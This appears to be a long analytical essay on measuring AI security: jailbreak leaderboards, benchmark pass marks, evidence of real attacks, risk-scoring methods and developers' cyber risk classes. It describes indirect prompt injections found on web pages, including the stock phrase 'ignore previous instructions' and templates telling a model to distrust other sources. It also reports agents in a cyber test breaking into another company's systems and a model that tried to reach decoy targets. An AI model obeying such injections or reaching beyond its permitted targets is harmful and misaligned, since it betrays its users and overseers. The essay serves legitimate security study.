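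Gray Swan counts each user message in its contests as an attempt, so one success in a ten-message conversation is a 10% success rate. The rate also depends on the attackers' skill. The tracker shows 157,308 successes in 5.7 million contest attempts, or 2.8%, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success. A contest with fewer beginners would probably produce a higher rate for the same models. Gray Swan sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it publishes its method with its results.

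*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost is a more useful basis for a threshold than the success rate per attempt, because a standards body can compare it with what a likely attacker can afford. However, the estimate depends on the tester's skill, and the cost will fall as tools improve.

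Older tests no longer separate the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations. A near-zero attack success rate may therefore be due more to the test than to the model's robustness. PromptArmor, another security vendor, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one it knows of with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon.

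### Whether a published grade can be a pass mark

Goel and colleagues suggest that an organisation set a maximum Resilience Gap for each hazard before it releases a system. Their results show that a limit on the gap alone has the same weakness as a limit on a classifier's performance drop. For sexual content, the average safe rate fell from 59.28% to 52.87%, a gap of only 6.4 points. The other 11 categories all had gaps of more than 15 points. A limit of 10 points would therefore fail those 11 and pass sexual content, which had the lowest safe rate both before and after the attack. A limit on unsafe answers under attack would avoid this.

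The grades also change meaning when the reference system changes. A system that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time is rated Good today, but if MLCommons later chose a reference system with a rate of 6%, the same system would be rated Poor. Relative grades are reasonable for a buyer comparing a product with its competitors, but a legal requirement needs a fixed reference rate or a published rule for changing it.

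MLCommons doesn't publish its attacks, which makes it harder for developers to train their systems on them but also prevents outside laboratories from repeating the test to settle a dispute. MLCommons describes the attacks privately to the owners of the systems it tests, so some developers could still prepare for the next round.

The benchmark's developers don't present v0.5 as ready for such use. They consider the judge's accuracy too low for a full release and state that the grades don't assess risk, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. The grades also don't measure how much harm a successful attack would do, which AI developers' own risk tiers are meant to capture. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope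 and how easy it is to use.

Goel and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for publishing an imperfect measure. Without independent measurement, a company that fixes jailbreaks quickly can't prove to customers that it does better than its rivals, so it has less reason to keep investing in defences. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents the benchmark as a tool for managing risk over time. An organisation that runs the same prompts and judge before and after an update can notice that its system has become less secure, even if the absolute figures are wrong. Cisco (2026) proposes similar checks, such as holding back a release if attack success rates rise for the most effective techniques.

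This argument is convincing for tracking one product, provided that the update doesn't change how often the judge errs. It is weaker for comparing products and weakest for certifying them. A shared measure can also do harm if developers train their models to refuse anything that resembles a test prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that addresses this by combining how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which makes success easier to define, and its makers call it a starting point.

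A published benchmark would be more defensible as a minimum requirement. If a product gives dangerous answers to well-known attacks, and human reviewers confirm a sample of those answers, an assessor can reasonably refuse to certify it. Passing shows only that the product resists those attacks, so it would then need an adaptive test, as a classifier would, with the number of attempts and the attackers' budget stated. A regulator could use the same two steps to check whether the adversarial testing that the AI Act requires for the most capable models reflects the state of the art.

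## Evidence from incidents, practitioners and auditors

Testers can make most classifiers and many language models fail. A standard that uses their results will protect people only if real attackers cause similar failures, and few records exist to show whether they do. Two reviews from 2022 and 2023 found little sign of such attacks, but they predate the widespread use of language-model agents that read email and browse the web.

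### Whether a robust model is worth its cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) advise most companies against building robust models, because these usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Those mistakes harm the company whether or not anyone attacks the model.

Their calculation uses the normal model's accuracy A, the accuracy z that the robust model gives up, and the share p of all inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the normal model and that the robust model handles an attack as well as any other input. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if:

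z < A × p

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model's accuracy can be at most 0.95 percentage points lower, so it must be at least 94.05%.

A successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. A customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may move the money abroad. If an attack costs k times as much, the condition becomes:

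k × p × (A − z) > (1 − p) × z

If the robust model is 88% accurate and p is still 1%, it is worth having only if a successful attack does about eight times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. This estimate is generous to the robust model. If tests show that attacks fool it 40% of the time and the normal model 48% of the time, that ratio, k, has to be about 87. The robust model also costs more to train.

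A test score can therefore change the answer by a factor of ten, but only after someone has estimated p and k. Raff and colleagues used judgement to choose values for nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge, and set p close to zero in five of them.

They also looked for real attacks, mainly in MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of case studies, and kept eight cases. Three were academic experiments, three were weaknesses that outsiders found and disclosed, and one was a dispute between search engines that involved no attack on a model. Only the eighth, a tax fraud in China, was a crime with a known loss.

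Most of their recommendations change the system around the model. An organisation can make a model harder to fool by requiring users to register, adding rules that don't depend on machine learning, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can protect training data by cryptographically signing each item and its label, which reveals later tampering. It can also keep the original data offline and watermark the working copy so that it can trace stolen data.

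Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of predictions, which would help estimate p. If reviewers check 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, p is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided they can recognise an attack.

The advice has exceptions. Robust models may be necessary for governments, banks, companies whose models go into other companies' products, and makers of software that attackers can take apart on their own computers. Raff and colleagues also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix their other weaknesses.

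### Simple tricks instead of gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial defences low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident that was caused by an adversarial example.

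A security company also gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that were decades old. This is good evidence about the pages that reached the experts, but an attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless would not have reached them.

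Their second case, Facebook's spam detection, shows why fooling one model may not be enough to get spam through. The system has several layers, and the early ones block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also responds with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked. The attack success rate for one of these models would probably overstate the weakness of the whole system.

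The third case is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise. A standard that limits only the number of queries would therefore fail to account for the attacker's time and skill. Researchers have rarely measured these. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

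Apruzzese and colleagues qualify the claim in their title. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, but it cites earlier work and offers no new incident data.

### Three cases from systems in use

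The Chinese tax fraud involved a government office that used face recognition to validate invoices. According to Raff and colleagues, criminals stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to imitate a live person's responses, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. A test limited to small pixel changes would have missed this, because the criminals made new images. A red team asked to register under a false identity might have found the weakness. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office should have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys.

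The second case is Cylance, an anti-virus product that used machine learning. Researchers took the software apart and found a list that it used to avoid false alarms. When they added text from that list to malicious files, the product rated the files as harmless. They disclosed the weakness, and Raff and colleagues do not report any criminal use of it. A test that limited the size of the change would have excluded this attack, since an attacker can add any amount of text to a file. But researchers had described a similar trick against spam filters as early as 2005, so a tester who tried known attacks from related fields could well have found it. This is one of the few cases where Raff and colleagues consider a robust model necessary.

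The most recent evidence concerns instructions that people have hidden in web pages for language models to follow. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The researchers checked the matches, rejected more than half, and confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

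Many of the injections were defensive. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to identify bots, while some 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations. One template contains instructions for the model to treat the page as the authority on a topic and distrust every other source. Site operators wrote about four in five of the injections in the main crawl, and about 70% of all injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

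Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The study does not document any losses.

A standard test would have covered most of these injections, because 54 templates account for 95% of them and nearly all explicitly tell the model to abandon its task. A fixed list of known attacks is therefore fairly representative of what an agent now meets on ordinary web pages, though it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker would try. However, the search could find only familiar wording, so both the count and the list would miss a carefully disguised attack.

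### What language-model agents have changed

Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. Today the same rule would exclude many prompt injections, because a person can type them without needing gradients or even an account with the service.

A successful attack on an agent can also do more damage than one on a spam filter, which would let a message through. A hijacked agent can delete files or run a program, as agents did in CAISI's laboratory tests.

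Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers prefer easy methods still holds, but it no longer supports giving attacks on the model a low priority, because such an attack may be the easiest method available when the target is an AI agent.

Some of the advice from 2023 is also harder to apply. For example, a company can't require registration from everyone who might email its assistant. It can still limit what the assistant may do, as NIST suggests. Random checks are still useful and, unlike a count of web pages, could show how often injections reach a particular product.

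### Attacks that leave no record

An attack enters a public database only if someone notices it, recognises the cause and publishes an account. A bank may notice a fraudulent payment but never learn that an altered document fooled its classifier, especially if it didn't keep the document. Researchers usually want to publish their attacks, while victims and criminals have reasons to keep quiet. This may explain why demonstrations outnumber crimes among the cases Raff and colleagues found.

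General figures on cybercrime give an idea of how much goes unreported. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British survey, covers 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. Of the businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the past year, only 40% reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation. The report warns that the survey misses attacks that nobody noticed.

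Suppose companies notice half of the attacks on their AI systems, trace half of those to the model, and report 40% of the ones they trace. Only one attack in ten would be recorded outside the company, and fewer would reach a public database. Nobody knows the real shares, so the number of database entries can't be converted into an attack rate. It would also be wrong to treat an empty database as evidence that a system is safe, or to assume that hidden attacks must be common because the database would miss them.

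### How many organisations test

Surveys of practitioners give very different results, partly because their questions differ. The British survey and the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) covered AI security in general. Three security companies asked more directly about testing or assessment, and their results appear in IT Brief New Zealand, Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn't* and THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026).

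| Survey | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and the Home Office | UK businesses that use, are adopting or are considering AI | Security practices for AI | 24% have them |
| World Economic Forum | Organisations in several world regions | A process to assess AI tools' security before deployment | 64% have one, up from 37% in 2025 |
| HackerOne, in IT Brief New Zealand | Organisations with AI systems | Formal testing of AI systems | Two-thirds test at least 61% of their systems |
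| SandboxAQ, in Help Net Security | 102 senior security leaders in the US and EU | A full security assessment | 28% have done one |
| Kiteworks, in THE Journal | 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries | Red teaming of AI | 6% of education organisations have done it |

Only the Kiteworks result is specifically about adversarial testing, and it is fragile. If the 225 respondents were spread evenly across the ten industries, about 22 worked in education, and 6% of that group would be one or two people. The Forum's 64% could include companies that only send their suppliers a questionnaire.

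The British survey is the best guide to ordinary businesses because its sample is representative. Only 31% of businesses use AI, are adopting it or are considering it, and those with security practices for it make up about 7% of all businesses. 13% of businesses had carried out penetration testing, in which testers try to break into an organisation's computer systems, and adversarial testing of AI models is probably rarer.

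The companies behind the other three surveys sell security products or services, so they benefit if customers worry about AI. HackerOne also reports that organisations testing at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to have had an AI-related incident. Testing may have helped, but these organisations may also have had larger security budgets. Overall, 84% of respondents reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. That figure combines harm with weaknesses that companies may have found themselves, and a company that never tests may have nothing to report.

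Testing may be lacking partly because the people who build models often aren't the ones who worry about attacks. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in cybersecurity but not in machine learning. They surveyed only 12 professionals, so this is very weak evidence. But they also cite larger interview studies, including one of 28 organisations and one of 72 practitioners, which found that people who work with machine learning often lacked security skills or awareness.

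### What auditors would need

An organisation that tests its systems still has to decide what the results prove. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish testing, which shows how a system behaves under certain conditions, from auditing, which means judging whether the evidence supports a particular claim. The 52% robust accuracy in the 1,000-image example supports a claim about one attack at one budget, but not the claim that the classifier is secure.

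To find out what such an audit should cover, Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and derived 43 requirements from them. They then invited 1,720 people found on GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement on a five-point scale, and used 128 of the responses. The comments led them to add a 44th requirement, covering outside models, data and services the audited system depends on.

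Several of the requirements address problems that the incidents and experiments reveal:

- The audit states its claim, the boundary of the system, the conditions it covers and what it leaves out.
- Auditors are independent and have enough access for the conclusion they want to draw.
- They probe the model with adversarial examples and other stresses, and use more than one method if one is not enough.
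- They check whether a failure comes from the model or from its interaction with software, services or people.
- They reassess the system after important changes, including new attack methods.
- The organisation logs the inputs, outputs and model versions that an investigator would need.

In the tax fraud, the check on interactions would have led auditors to examine the registration procedure as well as the face-recognition model. But an auditor could follow all the requirements and still accept a weak test, because they don't name a metric or set a pass mark, and the requirement on probing doesn't mention adaptive attacks.

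Of all the ratings, 81% were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements counted as strongly supported. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each item stated something an audit should do, and respondents didn't have to choose between items or consider who would pay. Independent review only just reached the top category of support, with 97 of 128 respondents agreeing when 96 were needed.

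The respondents also had limited experience. More than half were aged 18 to 24, four in five had assessed robustness for three years or less, and only a third had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tried the requirements in a real audit, so nobody knows whether using them would help auditors find more failures.

The logging requirement could be useful even before anyone agrees on a pass mark. If operators of AI agents kept the pages and messages their agents had read before a harmful action, investigators could tell a prompt injection from an ordinary error. The logs would contain private correspondence, so operators would need strict limits on who can see them and how long they are kept. But the logs would provide evidence about real attacks that neither laboratory tests nor today's incident databases can supply.

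## Methods that turn test results into risk scores and risk classes

Records of real attacks would supply one of the three numbers needed to calculate the risk that attacks pose to a system:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × success rate × damage per success

Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time on each of two systems. The first faces 200 attempts a year and loses €2,000 per success, so its expected annual loss is €20,000. The second faces two attempts a year and loses €2 million per success, so its expected annual loss is €200,000. Both systems would get the same result in an adversarial test, because the test measures only the success rate.

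The other two numbers are usually much less certain. If the second system's true success rate is somewhere between 4% and 6%, its expected loss is between €160,000 and €240,000. If attackers might try anywhere from once every five years to ten times a year, the expected loss is between €20,000 and €1 million, and few organisations have the data to narrow that range.

The number of attempts and the success rate must also use the same unit. If the laboratory's 5% is a rate per message but the company counts attackers, each of whom sends 50 messages, multiplying the two gives a figure that is far too low.

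The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread over time. The first system has about ten small losses a year. The second has no loss in nine years out of ten and loses at least €2 million in the other, which could bankrupt a small company.

### Key risk indicators

In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues at Volkswagen and the Berlin company neurocat adapted this kind of calculation to classifiers. Their main example is the vision system of a self-driving car.

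The tester first describes the scenarios that the car will meet. These might include regular fog and rain, and a 0.1% chance that someone has put an adversarial pattern on a street sign. The tester then chooses a loss function, which assigns an amount of damage to each output. Missing a pedestrian on the road, for example, should count for more than missing one who is standing well away from it. Finally, the tester runs the model on many images from each scenario and averages the damage. Each average is a key risk indicator, and a weighted sum gives the overall risk:

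risk = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₙρₙ

Here ρ is the indicator for a scenario and α is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Because the tester stores the individual results, they can change the weights without running the model again.

The weights matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. It treats all errors as equally harmful.

| Scenario | Weight | Error rate | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
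| Clear weather | 80% | 1% | 0.80 points |
| Rain | 15% | 4% | 0.60 points |
| Fog | 4.9% | 10% | 0.49 points |
| Attack | 0.1% | 48% | 0.05 points |

Attacks make up about 2.5% of the total risk. With the same test results, their share would be 72% if an error under attack did 100 times as much damage as any other, and 76% if the weights and damage were equal.

Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers they had trained in different ways. They changed the brightness and contrast of the images, rotated them, added shadows, noise, rain and fog, and ran three standard attacks. They treated every change in the predicted class as equally damaging and took a plain average of the indicators, so the trial didn't use realistic weights or damage values.

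The separate indicators were still informative. Adding noise and ordinary image changes to the training data helped against both random noise and attacks. A different training loss function helped a lot against attacks but hardly at all against other changes. But all three attacks rely on gradients, so gradient masking could also explain the second result.

The trial showed that the calculation is practical. It did not test whether the model with the lowest score would cause the least harm, and Schwerdtner and colleagues left realistic loss functions and scenario data to later work. Choosing a weight for attacks will remain harder than choosing one for fog, because the frequency of fog doesn't depend on which model a carmaker installs, while attackers may try more often once they learn that their attacks work.

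### The probability of undetected damage

*Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023), also from neurocat, assumes that an attack does damage only if it fools the model and nobody notices. For example, someone trying to get a copyrighted photograph past an upload filter gains little if the altered picture looks obviously wrong to a moderator. The paper defines risk as the probability of such damage multiplied by its size and keeps the size constant, so the method compares models that would do the same job.

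For each test image, the tester runs several attacks and keeps the smallest change that fools the model. The tester also has people inspect altered images to measure how often a change of a given size goes unnoticed. Each image then gets the chance that its smallest successful change would go unnoticed, or zero if every attack failed, and the probability of damage is the average of these values over all the images.

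Suppose the smallest successful changes on three images are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and no attack works on a fourth. If people overlook changes of these sizes 90%, 70% and 20% of the time, the probability of damage is:

(0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.45

For the same images, an ordinary attack success rate would be 25% with a budget of 2/255 and 75% with a budget of 8/255. The method uses a measurement of what people notice instead of a chosen budget.

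Asking people is slow, so Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that the chance of detection depends only on the size of the change. A company can then measure the curve once for copyrighted photographs and reuse it for every model it considers for that filter. A filter for violent images would need its own curve. The assumption is questionable because two changes of the same measured size can look very different to a person. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which measure of size best matches human perception.

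They compared four CIFAR-10 models on 200 images, using three attacks at eight budgets each.

| Model | Probability of damage | Attack success rate at 2/255 | Attack success rate at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.76 | 70% | 100% |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% |

The two middle models swap ranks when the budget changes, which supports using more than one budget. But the new measure hardly separates them either, since a difference of 0.01 means little with 200 images.

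The trial also had no human detectors. Klemenc and Trittenbach instead assumed that a change escapes notice as often as the four models, on average, withstand a change of that size. This makes each score relative to the group. If the attacks eventually succeed on every image, the group's average score under this formula must be close to one half, and these four scores average 0.49. Four much stronger models would have about the same average. Carmon-Semi's score of 0.33 therefore means that it did better than the others, not that an attack has a 33% chance of causing damage.

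Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that, for a given set of attacks and a suitable detection curve, their estimate is right on average and approaches the true value as the tester adds images. A stronger attack would find smaller changes and raise the true value. The method also assumes that an attack occurs, so a company that wants to calculate an expected loss still has to estimate the number of attempts.

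### FRAME

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method designed for people who know their own system well but little about adversarial machine learning. It ranks many kinds of attack that one type of attacker could make on one system, including attempts to copy the model or slow it down.

The system's owner fills in a questionnaire, which ChatGPT rewords to suit the product. The answers become numbers from 0 to 1 that describe how easily an attacker could do things such as change an input, and how much harm a wrong output or a data leak would do. For each attack, the program multiplies the numbers for the conditions the attack needs. It then takes the logarithm of each product and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.

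The success rate comes from published papers about similar attacks on similar systems. The program combines the numbers separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as a sticker on a sign:

likelihood = feasibility × success rate

score = 10 × [1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)] × impact

An attack with a digital feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 70% has a digital likelihood of 0.56. If its physical likelihood is 0.10, the combined likelihood is about 0.60. With an impact of 0.9, the attack scores 5.4 out of 10.

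The rescaling step makes scores hard to compare between systems. If three attacks have raw feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, rescaling converts these to 1, 0.5 and 0. If the owner then makes every attack ten times less feasible, the rescaled values are still 1, 0.5 and 0, and the scores barely change. FRAME can help an owner decide which attack to deal with first, but it can't reliably show that the system has become safer.

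The method also relies on attack success rates from academic papers instead of testing the system itself. ChatGPT extracted these rates, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. More than half of the papers are about computer vision, so the estimates for other fields are based on less evidence. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work, which probably makes the rates too high.

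Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in use, including an email malware filter and a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site. For the review model, the attacker was someone posing as a buyer. Two ways of writing reviews to win an undeserved rank scored 5.98 and 5.59, while attempts to slow the system down or copy it scored below 3. The owners agreed with this order, because misleading reviews would damage the site's credibility and someone would quickly notice a slowdown.

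A group of three experts rated the rankings' accuracy at an average of 9 out of 10 across the six systems. But they saw each ranking before judging it, which makes agreement more likely. A harder test would have been to have the experts rank the attacks themselves first, or to have a red team attack the systems.

Shapira and colleagues also update a score after adversarial training by multiplying it by the attack's new success rate. With a rate of 30%, the score of 5.98 falls to 1.80. However, the old score already includes the original success rate, which the new rate should replace. Under their method, the score of an attack that worked 30% of the time both before and after training would fall by 70%, even though the defence had achieved nothing.

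### Severity scores for software flaws

Security teams already rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10 on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how hard it is to exploit: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how complex the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user must act first. One concerns whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. The last three concern how badly the attack harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each answer has a fixed value, and a formula combines the values into the score.

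An email assistant might forward private messages when an incoming email contains hidden instructions. An attacker can exploit this flaw over the internet, without an account and without the user clicking on anything. If the analyst also rates the attack complexity as low and the loss of confidentiality as high, with no other damage, the score is 7.5, or "High". Changing the complexity rating to high lowers the score to 5.9, or "Medium".

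The formula doesn't include an attack's success rate. Hidden instructions that work 5% of the time could get the same score as ones that work 60% of the time. An analyst might rate the 5% attack as complex because it usually fails, or as simple because an attacker who sends 14 emails has a better than even chance of success, if the attempts are independent. The score also leaves out the number of attempts and the cost of the damage, so it measures severity rather than risk. Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced the formula with a scoring table based on experts' comparisons, but the table doesn't include a success rate either.

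OWASP, the software-security organisation, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Its 2025 draft averages the CVSS score with a second score out of 10 for the features of an AI agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, and then adjusts the result for the circumstances. The second score captures something that CVSS misses, since an assistant that can make payments is more dangerous than one that only summarises emails. But averaging can make a flaw look less severe once the agent features are included. If the email assistant scores 7.5 on CVSS and 4 for its agent features, the average is 5.75. An analyst again rates these features.

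Jailbreaks may get their own rating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with industry partners on a common one.

### Whether a model weakness can be patched

Scores such as CVSS help teams decide which flaws to fix first. This use assumes that the flaws can be fixed. When a program fails to check the length of an input, a programmer can add the check, and the attack then fails on every updated copy. A model's weakness to jailbreaks usually can't be traced to one place in the code. The developer can train the model to refuse a known jailbreak or add a filter for it, but a different wording may still work.

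Developers therefore handle jailbreaks more like spam than like software flaws. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested the jailbreaks it had found earlier to make sure its defences still covered them, and began a new round of red teaming. Marking a jailbreak as "fixed" in a database would be misleading, because the fix would apply only to the tested wordings and not to the weakness behind them.

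Developers can often patch the product around the model, for example by making the email assistant ask for approval before it forwards a message. A severity score works better for a missing approval step, which a team can fix and check, than for the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. For that tendency, it would be more useful to report how often attacks succeeded, when they were tested, and how much effort they took than to log an entry that someone can close.

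### Developers' risk classes

Developers of the most capable models also assign risk classes, but mainly from tests of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two classes, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Parts of its approach come from similar frameworks at Anthropic and Meta.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting important flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

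OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset "indicative thresholds". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as expert red teaming. The committee then forms a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A test score can therefore prompt further review but doesn't determine the risk class.

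OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, has three tiers for cyberattacks, the highest of which matches Critical. According to the framework, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is sensible because better tools or prompts may reveal abilities that a test missed.

The two documents define severe harm differently. The 2025 framework sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The newer document's definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Test results cannot determine either threshold, because both are policy choices.

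### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then assigned its first Critical rating to the model on 1 September 2026. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

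An outside evaluation had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on real software and hardware the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. Someone arguing against the Critical rating could cite the Elite result. The model also did better on Hard than on Medium, so these labels are not a reliable measure of difficulty for an AI system.

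Stronger evidence came in December from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network. The network was better protected than an earlier range and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute calls this a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

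Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even with so few runs, the measurement is fairly precise, because this result puts the true success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

Assigning the class from this measurement still takes judgement. The first condition for Critical refers to many real systems, but this test used one simulated network with no security team defending it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result fits the second condition better, because the model had to find its own route through a protected network. Its success is good evidence for the rating, but another committee could reasonably have asked for a test on a second network with active defenders.

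The test is useful in practice whatever the risk class. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. If a model makes attacks cheaper, companies may have to raise their estimates of how many they will face.

### Ability and resistance to attack

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is appropriate for testing what a model can do, because a refusal would hide an ability. An adversarial test of the released product has to leave the safeguards on, since it measures how easily someone can get past them.

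Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is therefore harder to misuse than its predecessor, but it is in a higher risk class because the class depends on ability. In the expected-loss formula, a model's ability mainly affects the damage per success, while its refusals affect the success rate.

Adversarial results matter at the next step, when OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Its staff must set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work, but the 2025 framework gives no figure, so an outsider can't tell whether 91.5% met the threshold or was only an improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with stronger protections on 3 September, two days after the Critical rating.

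OpenAI can also change the safeguards it requires without testing the model again. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

A model can also do harm when no one is trying to misuse it. After AI agents in a cyber test broke into another company's systems, OpenAI placed decoy targets in a simulated version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This rate measures the model's own behaviour, so a hacking score or refusal rate could not replace it.

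### Measurement and judgement in the final class

| Method | What testers measure on the system | What people have to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key risk indicators | Errors in each scenario | The scenarios, their weights and the damage | A score for one environment |
| Klemenc and Trittenbach | The smallest successful changes and, ideally, how often people notice them | Which attacks to include and the size of the damage | A ranking of models for one job |
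| FRAME | Nothing | Feasibility, impact and which papers are relevant | A ranking of attacks on one system |
| CVSS | Nothing, though a test may inform the answers | The answer to each question | A severity from 0 to 10 |
| OpenAI's risk classes | Performance on capability tests | Whether the evidence meets a written definition | High, Critical or neither |

Klemenc and Trittenbach's method relies most on measurement, partly because it leaves out the number of attacks and differences in damage. FRAME covers more of the factors that make up a risk, but gets its data on them from questionnaires and other people's experiments. OpenAI bases its risk class on extensive testing, but people still have to decide what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" target. The AI Act avoids this problem for most systems by classifying them by their use.

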